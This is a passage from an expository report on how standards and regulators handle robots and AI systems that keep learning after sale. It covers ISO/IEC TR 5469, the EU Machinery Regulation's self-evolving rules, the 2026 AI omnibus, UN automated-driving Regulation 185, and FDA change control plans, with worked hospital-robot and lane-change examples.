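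ISO/IEC TR 5469 deals with learning more directly. It covers AI inside a safety function, AI as a tool for developing one, and ordinary safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, as in ISO 10218. According to the report, continuous improvement of a model undermines earlier verification and validation. Training on common conditions can also make a model overlook rare but critical ones, as the hospital robot's quiet nights did. A draft of the report, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2023), includes chapters on switching away from a failing AI component and on supervising one to keep the system within safe limits. But a technical report only gives information and advice, so it doesn't require a maker to test again after a change.

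TS 22440, a technical specification in preparation, is meant to add requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, the specification's first part covers the same three uses of AI. Jelizaveta Konstantinova, who sits on a robotics committee of the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), described the committee draft after a presentation at the European Robotics Forum in 2026. The draft calls for an analysis of faults specific to AI, including data drift, and for statistical tests with stated confidence levels and representative data. It also calls for monitoring after deployment, with a component that detects falling performance in real time and a way for people to supervise the system.

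This would suit a learning robot better than a single test before sale. But a monitor for falling performance might not have detected the hospital robot's mistake during the forty nights, because every trip went well. Representative data would have included daytime trips through corridor A, and the robot had never made one.

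## The EU Machinery Regulation and self-evolving behaviour

Standards such as ISO 10218 are voluntary, but a robot maker has to comply with machinery law to sell robots in the European Union. From 20 January 2027 that law will be *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces a directive from 2006. The regulation has rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic", but it does not define that phrase.

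The regulation covers most powered machines with moving parts, including factory arms and hospital delivery robots. Exceptions include cars, aircraft and machines built for temporary use in research laboratories. Before selling a robot, the manufacturer must show that it meets the health and safety requirements in Annex III, draw up a declaration of conformity and attach the CE marking.

### Did the older directive ban learning?

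The RoboSAPIENS project began from the belief that the earlier Machinery Directive prevented the legal use of any robot with a learned element in its control system. Larsen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that one requirement of the directive had this effect, but they did not name it. The official documents suggest otherwise. The preamble to the new law, *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (European Union, 2023), notes that machines able to learn new actions had recently come onto the market. It also cites a European Commission report that found "gaps" in the directive's treatment of new technologies, which a general ban on learned control would not have left.

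The Commission's 2021 proposal for the new law, in a German text from the Bundestag, lists similar problems, such as software updates that change how a machine behaves after its sale. *Sichere Maschinen* (2021), from KAN, Germany's commission for occupational safety and standards, explains the obstacle more convincingly. Manufacturers must be able to assess the risks of their products, which is difficult if a neural network protects people from moving parts, because its designers often can't explain its behaviour even afterwards.

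This would have made a learned safety function hard to justify, but it would not have stopped a learned policy from choosing tasks for a robot that has a fixed safety system. Larsen and colleagues may have been thinking of the rule, found in both laws, that errors in control logic must not lead to hazardous situations. A fixed safety system can keep many such errors harmless.

The directive still applies to robots that reach the market before 20 January 2027. A robot sold in December 2026 could keep learning for years without being subject to the new rules on learning, unless someone substantially modifies it.

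### Foreseeing what a robot will learn

Annex III begins with the risk assessment, in which the manufacturer identifies the hazards, estimates the risks and then removes or reduces them. If the machine learns, the assessment must include hazards that might arise later in its life from the "intended evolution" of its behaviour, if they are foreseeable at the time of sale. According to the preamble, it should also cover software updates the manufacturer already foresees.

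The maker therefore has to assess what the robot could learn to do as well as what it does on delivery. For the hospital robot, an engineer could vary each learned number across its possible range. Once the estimate for corridor A falls below 0.06, the robot switches to A, so the assessment has to cover daytime trips there. This is easy with one learned number and two corridors, but nobody can list everything that a network with millions of parameters might learn to do, so its maker would have to restrict the learning or rely on tests.

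The word "foreseeable" limits the duty, and makers and authorities may disagree about what it includes. An engineer who knew that the robot pooled its day and night data could have foreseen its mistake. It is less clear whether anyone should have foreseen that a robot learning to plug in a network cable would start pressing and wiggling the connector. Annex III also takes the state of the art into account, so a maker that cannot fully meet a requirement with existing technology must come as close as possible.

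### Changes a robot must not make to itself

Section 1.2.1 of Annex III limits the learning itself. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, including during any learning phase. The same ban appears later in the section without reference to safety functions, along with a requirement that parameters must not change in an uncontrolled way if that could be hazardous.

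The ban clearly prevents a robot from shrinking its own protective field because nobody has come near it for forty nights. The hospital robot's estimate for corridor A is harder to classify. A strict reading would ban any learning that brings the robot closer to people. A looser reading would allow all learning as long as a fixed scanner reliably stops the robot in time. The looser reading is more practical, but it may allow too much. The regulation defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health, which seems to include bringing a patient the wrong medicine, an error that a scanner can't prevent.

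A maker could come close to meeting even the strict reading by letting the robot raise its estimate of a corridor's risk but never lower it below the figure in the risk assessment. After forty quiet nights, the robot would still score corridor A at 120 and corridor B at 96, so it would keep taking B, which has the lower score. If a busy clinic moved to corridor B, the robot could still respond by raising its estimate for B. But it could never learn that a corridor had become safer than the assessment assumed.

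A self-evolving control system must also never cause the machine to act beyond its "defined task and movement space", which the manufacturer defines. The hospital robot may switch to corridor A during the day if the definition includes both corridors at all hours, but not if it includes A only at night. A wide definition leaves more room for learning but gives the manufacturer more hazards to assess. The rule is hardest to reconcile with robots that learn new tasks in use, for example from a customer's demonstration video. The manufacturer would have to define the task broadly enough to include jobs that nobody has thought of yet, and then assess the hazards of those jobs.

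### Records and corrections

Section 1.2.1 also requires a control system to log each version of the safety software uploaded after the sale, along with data about interventions, and to keep the log for five years after the upload. A self-evolving machine must also be able to record data on how its software-based safety systems make safety-related decisions, and this data must remain available for one year after collection. After an accident, the log would show which safety software the robot was running, and the decision data could show why it did not stop.

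Neither record has to include the choice of corridor if the route software performs no safety function. Section 1.1.9, on tampering, may help because it requires the machine to collect evidence of any modification to its software or configuration, and a learned estimate might count as configuration. If it doesn't, the hospital robot could spend its forty nights in corridor A without producing any record that the law requires.

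The log and the decision data are kept only to show a national authority, if it makes a reasoned request, that the machine conforms. Section 1.2.1 does not give an injured person, such as a nurse, the right to see them.

A self-evolving machine must also be correctable at all times so that it stays safe. For the hospital robot, that could mean resetting one number from 49 to 9. For a neural network, it probably means keeping an approved version to return to, because retraining takes hours or days.

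### Saying what it will do and why

Section 1.1.6, on ergonomics, requires makers, "where relevant", to adapt self-evolving machines to respond appropriately to people, through words, gestures or movement, and to communicate their planned actions to operators, such as what the machine is going to do and why.

Communicating the reasons for a planned action could be a useful safeguard. Suppose the hospital robot displayed its route before setting off at noon, along with its estimate of a 2% chance of a near-collision in corridor A. A nurse who knows how crowded the corridor is at that time would see that the estimate was wrong. But the duty to communicate plans applies to operators, the people who install, run, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine, and not to visitors in the corridor.

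Some robots act without a reason they could report. Physical Intelligence's π*0.6, for example, ranks actions only during training. Its maker could add a program that generates explanations, but nothing would guarantee that they matched the cause of a movement. Fisher and colleagues favour agents with explicit beliefs and plans, which could report the belief that triggered a plan.

### Which robots need an outside assessment

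Manufacturers assess most machines themselves, but Part A of Annex I lists six categories that always require a notified body, an outside organisation officially authorised to assess products. Point 5 covers separately sold safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. Point 6 covers machines with such systems built in, but "in respect only of those systems".

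| Robot | Who assesses the learned part |
|---|---|
| Learns which corridor to take, while a fixed scanner stops it for people | The manufacturer |
| Has a built-in camera system that stops it for people and keeps learning to recognise them | A notified body, for the camera system only |
| Uses a separately sold camera system that keeps learning in the same way | A notified body, for the component |
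| Has a built-in camera system with a frozen neural network | Disputed |

When a manufacturer needs a notified body, Article 25(2) gives it three options. The body can examine a sample of the product, after which the manufacturer ensures that every copy matches it. The body can instead approve and monitor the manufacturer's quality system, or examine each machine individually. The first option suits a learning system poorly, because the copies stop matching the sample once they learn. Approving the quality system probably suits frequent updates best, since the notified body can look at how the manufacturer tests them.

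### A robot that learns only its priorities

Many manufacturers will want to build the first type of robot in the table, which has learned priorities and fixed safety functions. Most of the rules on learning still apply to this type.

| Duty | Does it apply to the hospital robot with a fixed scanner? |
|---|---|
| Assess foreseeable hazards from what the robot may learn | Yes |
| Prevent learned changes that could lead to a hazardous situation | Yes |
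| Keep the robot within its defined task and movement space | Yes |
| Make correction possible at all times | Yes |
| Communicate planned actions to operators | Yes, where relevant |
| Log versions of safety software for five years | Yes, but not versions of the route model |
| Keep data on safety decisions for one year | Yes for the scanner's software, but not for the choice of corridor |
| Have a notified body assess the learning | No |

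No outside body has to check before the sale that the maker has met these duties. The maker must keep its technical documentation for at least ten years, and authorities can request it, including the source code if they need it to check compliance. The source code may not tell them much about what the robot has learned, because the regulation defines it as software in a programming language that humans can understand, which hardly describes the parameters of a neural network.

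### Why planned learning is not a substantial modification

A machine can change so much after its sale that someone has to assess it again. The regulation calls this a substantial modification. The change may be physical or digital, but it has to meet three conditions:

1. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
2. The change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
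3. The change makes further protection necessary. This means either guards or protective devices that require a change to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Anyone who makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's duties and must carry out a new conformity assessment. Private users who modify their own machines for their own use are exempt.

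If the manufacturer planned the learning, the first condition is not met, so the hospital robot needs no new assessment when it changes corridor. A lawyer might object that the manufacturer planned the learning but did not foresee its result. Even if a court agreed, the third condition would be hard to meet, because the robot needs a better estimate rather than a new guard.

The exemption is sensible, since a robot that keeps learning might otherwise need repeated conformity assessments. The original risk assessment is meant to cover planned learning instead. But planned learning can also create a hazard that nobody could have foreseen at the time of sale, which falls outside the risk assessment and doesn't count as a substantial modification either. The manufacturer must still correct, withdraw or recall the robot if it has reason to believe that the robot does not conform, and must alert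 the authorities if there is a risk to people. However, the manufacturer may have no such reason until the first near-collisions occur.

A customer who retrains a robot can become its manufacturer in law. Suppose a factory fine-tunes an arm in a way its maker never planned. The arm now swings further, and the factory has to add a light curtain and connect it to the safety controller. This meets all three conditions, so the factory becomes the manufacturer. If the maker had planned for customers to fine-tune the arm, the change would probably not meet the first condition, and the maker should have assessed the hazard before selling the arm. The threshold is lower for importers and distributors, who take on the manufacturer's duties if they modify a product in any way that might affect its compliance.

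### Does a frozen model evolve?

Companies disagree about whether "self-evolving" covers models that were trained before sale and no longer change. The testing company Intertek (2025) argues that it does, though it accepts that the regulation does not define the term and that most AI in machines is frozen. In its view, the risk comes from behaviour that emerged through training, which is hard to predict even after training stops. A pre-trained network that detects anomalies in factory equipment would therefore count as self-evolving.

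Metalltechnische Industrie's *Die neue Maschinen Verordnung* (2026), a presentation from the Austrian metal technology industry's association, takes the opposite view and places fully trained AI outside points 5 and 6, citing recital 55 of the preamble. *MVO und Product Compliance* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, likewise excludes systems that cannot learn or evolve, that only carry out programmed functions, or whose training is complete.

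The narrow reading fits the text better. "Self-evolving" suggests a machine that changes itself, and the rules on intended evolution and learning phases make most sense for changes after the sale. Intertek cites no specific provision for its view. The broad reading has a better argument from purpose, because one official reason for putting a product in Part A is uncertainty about how to assess a new technology's risks, which also applies to frozen networks. Intertek sells assessments and the association's members would have to pay for them, so both sides have a financial interest in the answer.

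Under the narrow reading, a maker could retrain a person detector every week on data from its fleet and release each version frozen without needing a notified body under point 6, because every version is fully trained. Yet that detector may change more in a year than one that adjusts itself on site. A frozen network with a growing store of memories would probably still count as self-evolving, because the regulation refers to the machine's behaviour rather than its parameters.

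The dispute matters most for built-in safety systems. A separately sold device that detects people is already in Part B of Annex I, even if it uses no AI. Its maker can avoid a notified body only by fully applying harmonised standards (standards the EU officially recognises as a way to comply) that cover all the relevant requirements. The European Commission's draft minutes, *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), record concerns that existing standards cover the AI requirements only partly. A separately sold device may therefore need a notified body for now on either reading, while a frozen built-in system needs one only on the broad reading.

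An official guide could help settle the question, though it won't be binding. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission's expert group endorsed the first four chapters on 5 November 2026. One of them covers section 1.2.1, but only the points on outside influences and the five-year log, not changes a machine learns. The guide's editors reported in October that they had not yet agreed on the draft about AI safety functions. Manufacturers may therefore have to decide for themselves how to interpret the rules before the regulation applies in January.

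### The 2026 AI omnibus

Until 2026, an AI system with a safety function in a machine was due to come under both the Machinery Regulation and the high-risk rules of the AI Act. On 27 July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a different section of the AI Act's Annex I, so the high-risk duties no longer apply to machines directly.

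The Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. It will do so through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block. The new requirements must reflect those of the AI Act and ensure a consistent level of protection. Until the EU recognises standards for AI under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards to show that they comply.

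The AI Act's duty to monitor products after their sale would be the most useful addition for robots that learn, since the Machinery Regulation relies mainly on what the manufacturer can foresee beforehand. It is unclear whether that duty would apply to a robot that learns only its priorities. Under the omnibus, software used solely for performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation has no safety function, and choosing the quickest corridor seems to count as service efficiency. But the omnibus also defines safety components to include any component whose failure endangers people, so a route planner that sends a robot into a crowd might qualify.

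The 2024 version of the AI Act treated a safety component as high-risk only if the product needed an outside assessment. If that condition still applies and the narrow reading of "self-evolving" prevails, many frozen safety systems may be exempt from the new AI requirements as well as from assessment by a notified body.

KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes the change for machinery as sudden and long contentious. The German government had pushed for it. Bracy's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* reports that Chancellor Friedrich Merz told chief executives he wanted to exempt industrial AI from the Act where possible. Technology companies were divided about the deal as a whole. DIGITALEUROPE, an industry association, welcomed the exemption for machinery but regretted that medical devices did not get one. The Computer & Communications Industry Association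 called the deal a missed opportunity for genuine simplification.

The European consumer organisation BEUC objected that the deal removes critical AI systems from the rules and allows delegated acts that could weaken existing safeguards. The objection about delegated acts is only partly right for machinery, because the omnibus requires protection consistent with the AI Act. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational risk body EUROGIP, explains that lawmakers intended to reorganise the duties rather than drop them, and that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

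Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, give the view of the European Trade Union Confederation. They describe a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague and leaves no record that would let the driver or a safety representative find the cause. They accept that the AI Act's standards will provide some continuity, but argue that standards cannot create a protection that the law does not guarantee.

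In their example, the duty to keep data can depend on how self-evolving behaviour is defined. If the forklift's braking system keeps learning, section 1.2.1 requires it to keep a year of decision data, although only an authority could demand to see it. If the model is frozen and the narrow reading is correct, the section does not require that data at all. The Machinery Regulation also restricts what a machine may learn, so Ståhl and Romani slightly overstate the difference when they write that it has no equivalent AI-specific obligations, though they are right about data governance and bias.

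They are also worried about the wait until August 2028. The wait is only partly due to the transfer to the Machinery Regulation, because the omnibus also postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties for AI in other products to the same date. If the Commission is on time, machines will get their AI requirements no later than those products. If it is late, those duties will start for the other products on 2 August 2028, while a robot with a learning safety system will still be subject only to the Machinery Regulation's present rules.

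## The 2026 UN regulation on automated driving

The UN's new rules on automated driving go further than the EU Machinery Regulation in requiring manufacturers to monitor their vehicles after sale and report what goes wrong. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the rules on 24 June 2026. They cover systems that do all the driving in cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles.

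The rules contain few fixed tests. A co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules.

The hospital robot would not come under these rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that expert groups working for the forum concluded that delivery robots might need their own vehicle category. But the hospital robot's maker would face the same question as a carmaker about whether an approval still holds after the software has changed.

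### Two agreements

The forum adopted two texts on the same subject because its members belong to two different agreements. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement. An authority in one country approves a type of vehicle before it goes on sale, and the other countries that apply the regulation recognise that approval. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement and creates no approvals, which suits the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, each country is expected to begin adopting all or part of a GTR into its own law. A country that decides it can't do so explains why to the forum in writing.

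| | UN Regulation No. 185 | GTR No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 1958 | 1998 |
| Effect | Countries recognise each other's approvals | Each country decides what to put into national law |
| Status in December 2026 | Not yet in force | Established in June, but binds no manufacturer until a country acts |
| Next step | Enters into force at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the parties object | National decisions |

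In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected the rules to enter into force about a month after the vote. That was too early for Regulation 185, because the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object.

The law firm Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the GTR into its regulations, though it may influence what US regulators accept as good evidence (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). China told the forum's working party that its national regulation builds on the draft GTR and adds more detailed provisions.

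Mutual recognition makes the first approval very important. In January, Switzerland asked whether the draft's competence requirements for authorities also apply to those that receive an approval from abroad. The UK's representative answered that they apply only to authorities that grant one. A country may therefore have to accept a car because its safety case convinced a foreign authority, even if the country's own experts would not have been convinced.

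### What the manufacturer has to show

The manufacturer first needs a safety management system, a set of processes for finding and controlling risks from development until the last vehicle is off the road. Internal and independent auditors check it periodically. They examine the company rather than the car, so they can show that engineers review every change but not that a particular review was done well.

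In the safety case, the manufacturer must then argue that the driving system is free from unreasonable risk in the conditions it is built for. The manufacturer must describe those conditions, including the area, road types, weather and other traffic. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads, and the manufacturer must show that its simulations are credible. For example, a simulated emergency stop in the rain proves little unless someone has compared the simulated tyres with real ones. The authority can ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests.

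Once the vehicles are in use, the manufacturer must notify the authority promptly of critical occurrences, send short-term reports on critical and significant ones, and report periodically on wider trends. Each vehicle carries a recorder for safety-related driving data.

The requirements for driving contain hardly any numbers. The system must drive at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver", and its behaviour must not cause a collision. UN Regulation 157, an older regulation on automated lane keeping, is much more specific. According to the text on Lexploria, a car travelling at 60 km/h must stay at least 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, behind the vehicle in front, which an inspector can measure. Under the new rules, the manufacturer explains how it has interpreted the comparison with a human driver, and a draft passage in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*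 adds that no single approach is presumed better.

### When the driving software changes

UN Regulation 156 applies to software updates to vehicles. Before releasing an update, the manufacturer assesses whether it affects the vehicle's compliance with the rules under which it was approved. The guidance that GlobalAutoRegs summarises also covers documenting the update, securing it and informing the user. An identification number shows which approval-relevant software a vehicle has, and the latest version of the regulation makes this number mandatory for updates after registration, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

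Regulators have mostly treated a retrained model like any other new software. GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) records that the carmakers' association OICA supported the working party's view that each new version of AI software relevant to a vehicle's approval needs approval under Regulation 156 before deployment. A year later, the working party discussed *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023), a paper by OICA and the parts suppliers' association CLEPA. France welcomed the principle that developers should validate software and then freeze it.

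When an individual car learns on its own, there is no new version for anyone to approve. The international motoring federation FIA (2021) wanted to forbid self-learning during operation, and in 2023 an expert from the UN's telecommunications agency advised the working party to consider a general ban. Neither opinion had legal force. The UN's summaries of the new rules and of the draft guidance mention neither a ban nor a permission. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in September 2026 the drafting group listed "software parameter adaptation" among the subjects for its second phase, so the group evidently considers the matter open.

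For now, a manufacturer would probably struggle to get a car that keeps learning after deployment approved. Regulation 156 is written for updates that someone assesses before they reach the vehicle, but a car that adjusts its own parameters would change before anyone had assessed the change. Its software identification number would stay the same while its driving changed. The same would be true of a car with a frozen model and a growing store of memories.

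Regulators also haven't settled how large a change has to be before the manufacturer needs a new or extended approval. It seems clear that a new seat-heating program shouldn't affect the approval of the driving system, and that an update that lets a motorway-only car drive in cities should. A retrained driving model lies somewhere in between. "System updates and thresholds" is another subject on the second-phase list, and the group's final drafts are due by January 2029. The guidance document could be adopted in March 2027, but it can't introduce new requirements.

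In October, the Netherlands proposed a way to avoid many of these decisions. A manufacturer that ran an AI management system covering its data, model development, testing, change control and monitoring would not need re-approval for each model update. Medical-device regulators similarly approve some changes in advance. The Dutch proposal would be practical for a company that retrains every week, but a well-run process can still produce a bad model.

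### A planner that accepts smaller gaps

Suppose passengers complain that a manufacturer's driverless cars wait too long to change lanes. The manufacturer retrains the planner, the part of the software that decides when to move, on recordings from its fleet. At 60 km/h, the old planner changed lanes only if the car would end up at least 1.6 seconds behind the vehicle in front. The new one changes lanes with a gap as short as 1.2 seconds, which reduces the minimum distance from 26.7 metres to 20.

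To find out whether 20 metres is enough, let both vehicles travel at speed $v$. The one in front brakes at a rate $b_f$, and the driverless car brakes at a rate $b$ after a delay $\tau$. If the car brakes no harder than the vehicle in front, it needs a distance of at least

$$d = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b} - \frac{v^2}{2b_f}.$$

With a delay of half a second, the results are as follows.

| Situation | Braking of the driverless car | Braking of the vehicle in front | Distance needed | Is 20 m enough? |
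|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 7 m/s² | 7 m/s² | 8.3 m | Yes |
| Wet road, and the driverless car has worn tyres | 4 m/s² | 7 m/s² | 23.2 m | No |

The old planner's 26.7 metres would have been enough in both cases.

During development, the safety management system should require the engineers to ask what the new planner could affect. If most of the recordings come from dry days, the planner may do very well in simulations based on them. But if the manufacturer says its cars can drive in rain, the safety case needs evidence for rain, and an assessor can ask for it. Tests on a wet track would show whether the simulated tyres are realistic. Ordinary road tests would help less, because the vehicle in front rarely brakes that hard. Once the engineers found the problem, they could make the planner keep the old gap when the road is wet.

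Under Regulation 156, the manufacturer first decides whether the update affects compliance. It should conclude that it does, because smaller gaps bear directly on the requirement not to cause collisions. The authority would then examine the revised safety case and could order tests before extending the approval. But the manufacturer might argue that nothing relevant has changed, because many competent and careful humans accept a gap of 1.2 seconds and the planner still drives like one. That argument would be much harder to make if the manufacturer had promised a gap of at least 1.6 seconds in the original safety case. An authority that wants to be told about such changes should therefore require numerical limits in the safety case, even though the regulation sets none.

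In the United States, no authority would have to approve the planner before release. The manufacturer would release it on its own responsibility, and NHTSA could investigate if a defect emerged.

To release an update, the manufacturer secures it, sends it to the cars and tells their users. Starting with a small part of the fleet would be wise, though a rare fault takes longer to appear in fewer cars.

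The manufacturer could then monitor the distances its cars keep. In October, the European Commission presented research on indicators of this kind, using a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Given a random crash and a random stretch of normal driving, an indicator based on distance to the vehicle ahead would rank the crash as more dangerous 88.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

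This indicator would change on the new planner's first day, but it would show only that the cars now keep smaller gaps, which was the purpose of the update. To learn whether the smaller gaps are dangerous, the manufacturer would have to examine hard braking and near misses, treating wet days separately.

### Objections to the safety-case approach

In February 2026, Consumer Reports (2026) and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, sent NHTSA comments on the draft GTR. They agree that there needs to be a way to measure how an automated driving system compares with a competent and careful driver, but disagree about who should check the result.

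Consumer Reports welcomes the safety case because it has to stay valid as the software changes, but fears that it could become a manufacturer's statement that nobody reviews, so it wants an independent assessment. The Alliance doubts that outside testers have the technical ability to judge these systems in complex traffic. It supported adopting the GTR, but objects that the rules regulate a company's internal processes, including the qualifications of people who work on simulations, without specifying how much validation is enough.

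The Alliance also calls the ban on causing collisions unachievable, partly because other road users behave unpredictably. This objection seems only partly right, since a car that another driver hits has not necessarily caused the collision. The Alliance's complaint about sufficient validation is stronger, because neither a manufacturer nor an authority can tell from the text when the new planner has been tested enough.

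A fixed gap of 1.6 seconds is longer than the car needs on a dry road and may be too short on ice. A safety case can justify different gaps for different conditions, which is an advantage over a single table, but it requires an assessor who thinks to ask about factors such as worn tyres.

The drafters know that the text needs work. In September the UK listed requirements in Regulation 185 that lack matching instructions for assessors, and instructions that match no requirement. Japan wants the second phase to consider end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to deciding how to drive. Japan is concerned that investigators may be unable to reproduce such a system's behaviour or find the cause of an accident.

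In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA welcomed the new rules but called them a beginning, and said the true test would come from experience on the road. If so, other road users are part of that test, and it matters how quickly monitoring finds a fault.

### How quickly monitoring finds a fault

Suppose the fleet has 1,000 identical cars that each drive 10 hours a day, or 10,000 hours a day in total.

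| Fault in the new planner | How long the fleet takes to reveal it |
|---|---|
| Needless hard braking once in 100 hours | About 100 cases on the first day |
| A new kind of crash once in a million hours | 100 days on average until the first |
| A doubling of all crashes, from one to two per million hours | About 1,000 days |

The last figure is so high because some crashes would have happened anyway. In 1,000 days, the fleet drives 10 million hours, so the manufacturer would expect 10 crashes at the old rate and 20 at the new one. If it raised the alarm at 16 crashes, it would have about an 84% chance of detecting the doubling and a 5% chance of a false alarm. By the rule of three, a crash-free first day would rule out only rates above one crash in about 3,300 hours. If the manufacturer released a new planner every week, a fault that causes one crash in a million hours would have only about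 a 7% chance of causing a crash before the next version replaced it.

Investigators can sometimes identify a fault from a single crash, without statistics. If the recorder shows that the car followed too closely on a wet road, the manufacturer can correct every car at once, because they all run the same planner. This is the best argument for monitoring a fleet of identical vehicles. Consumer Reports also wants manufacturers to report the miles their systems drive, which are needed to calculate a crash rate.

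Much of this advantage disappears if each car learns for itself. Suppose one car has learned a habit that makes it crash once in 1,000 hours. The fleet's average rises by only one crash per million hours, so the problem would again take about 1,000 days to show up in the total, although the car would crash about every 100 days. The manufacturer would therefore have to count each car's crashes separately. Two crashes by the same car in one year would stand out, because in a normal fleet of this size the chance that any car has two is below 1%.

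By then, the car would already have crashed twice. The manufacturer could reset it, but would still not know what the other 999 cars had learned. To find out whether any of them had learned the same behaviour, the manufacturer would need a copy of the model from the car that crashed, and would have to test the others.

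## Medical devices and approval of changes in advance

Car regulators mostly assess a software update once the manufacturer has finished it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can also approve changes before the manufacturer makes them. The manufacturer describes the planned changes, and the tests each new version must pass, in a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device. The manufacturer can then release any change that follows the plan without applying again.

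According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, which suits AI-enabled devices badly. In 2019 the FDA proposed predetermined change control plans, which let it approve changes in advance, and Congress wrote them into law in December 2022. The FDA gave detailed guidance in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and reissued it in August 2025, keeping the same three parts for a plan. The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan generally breaks the law, and the FDA can seek to have the device seized.

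### What a plan contains

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and the reason for it. The FDA recommends limiting the list to a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test, such as retraining on new data or accepting images from another make of camera. Every change has to keep the device within its intended use.

The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. Developers must not have access to the test data, which should generally come from different sites than the training data. The manufacturer compares each new version with both the original and the previous version, so that small declines in performance can't add up unnoticed. If a version fails for a reason connected with the plan, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release that version.

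The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together. Two changes that are harmless separately can be harmful in combination. For example, if one update makes a care robot speak more quietly and another lets it treat silence as a refusal, a resident who doesn't hear the robot offer a drink won't get one.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as the monitor's ability to detect instability stays within an agreed margin of the original. But if the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer has to apply again before advertising that ability, even though it could help patients.

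### Automatic changes and local differences

The FDA is willing to consider plans in which software changes the model without human review. It acknowledges that this adds complexity and suggests that manufacturers set "boundaries or guardrails" for the automatic updates. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning.

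A plan can also let devices change differently at different sites or for different patients. The manufacturer then has to say which local conditions justify a change, and the labelling has to describe the version in use at each site. In another of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings and releases the new version only at the hospitals it suits. If the manufacturer has to judge the results against a reference standard other than the one in the plan, it needs to apply again, even though the plan included the change.

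### A surgical robot with an authorised plan

The Maestro, made by the French company Moon Surgical, has two arms that hold the camera and instruments during keyhole surgery. Its ScoPilot feature recognises instruments in the camera's video and, when the surgeon tells it to, moves the camera to follow one of them. In the documents for its June 2025 clearance, the FDA (2025) authorised a plan that allows two changes. Moon Surgical may retrain the model to recognise familiar types of instrument more accurately and in more brands, and it may add cautery hooks, which surgeons use to cut or seal tissue, to the types the model recognises.

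Each new version of the software has to pass the same tests as the instruments the FDA had already cleared. Users receive a release note and a new manual, and a Moon Surgical employee installs the software, so the robot doesn't learn during operations. The plan covers changes to which instruments the robot can recognise, but not to its brakes or speed limits. This is a cautious use of advance approval, much narrower than approving a robot that revises its own priorities.

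Manufacturers have also used such plans to update devices already on the market. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease. The new version had to meet the accuracy targets set for the original and perform no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients.

In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) found such plans for only 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices (5.4%) that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that public documents covered all the recommended elements for only 72% of these plans. A hospital that buys one of the other dozen or so devices can't fully find out from those documents how the device may change. The researchers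 call the low number of plans a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers to using them haven't been identified. The FDA has also drafted guidance on plans for medical devices in general, which could let a robot's maker plan hardware changes too.

### Dynamic certification

A change control plan covers what may change in the device, whereas *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to change what an autonomous system may do and where. A certificate would list permitted pairs of use and context, such as "deliver parcels" and "in suburbs", and assessors would revise the list as evidence accumulated. The paper compares this with the way the FDA first allows limited use of a new drug under close supervision, and permits wider use only as studies show that it is safe. It calls the FDA's process an "existence proof" that staged approval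 can work.

The comparison with drug trials supports approving a robot in stages better than it supports letting the robot learn during those stages, because a drug, unlike a learning robot, does not change between its first trial and its last.

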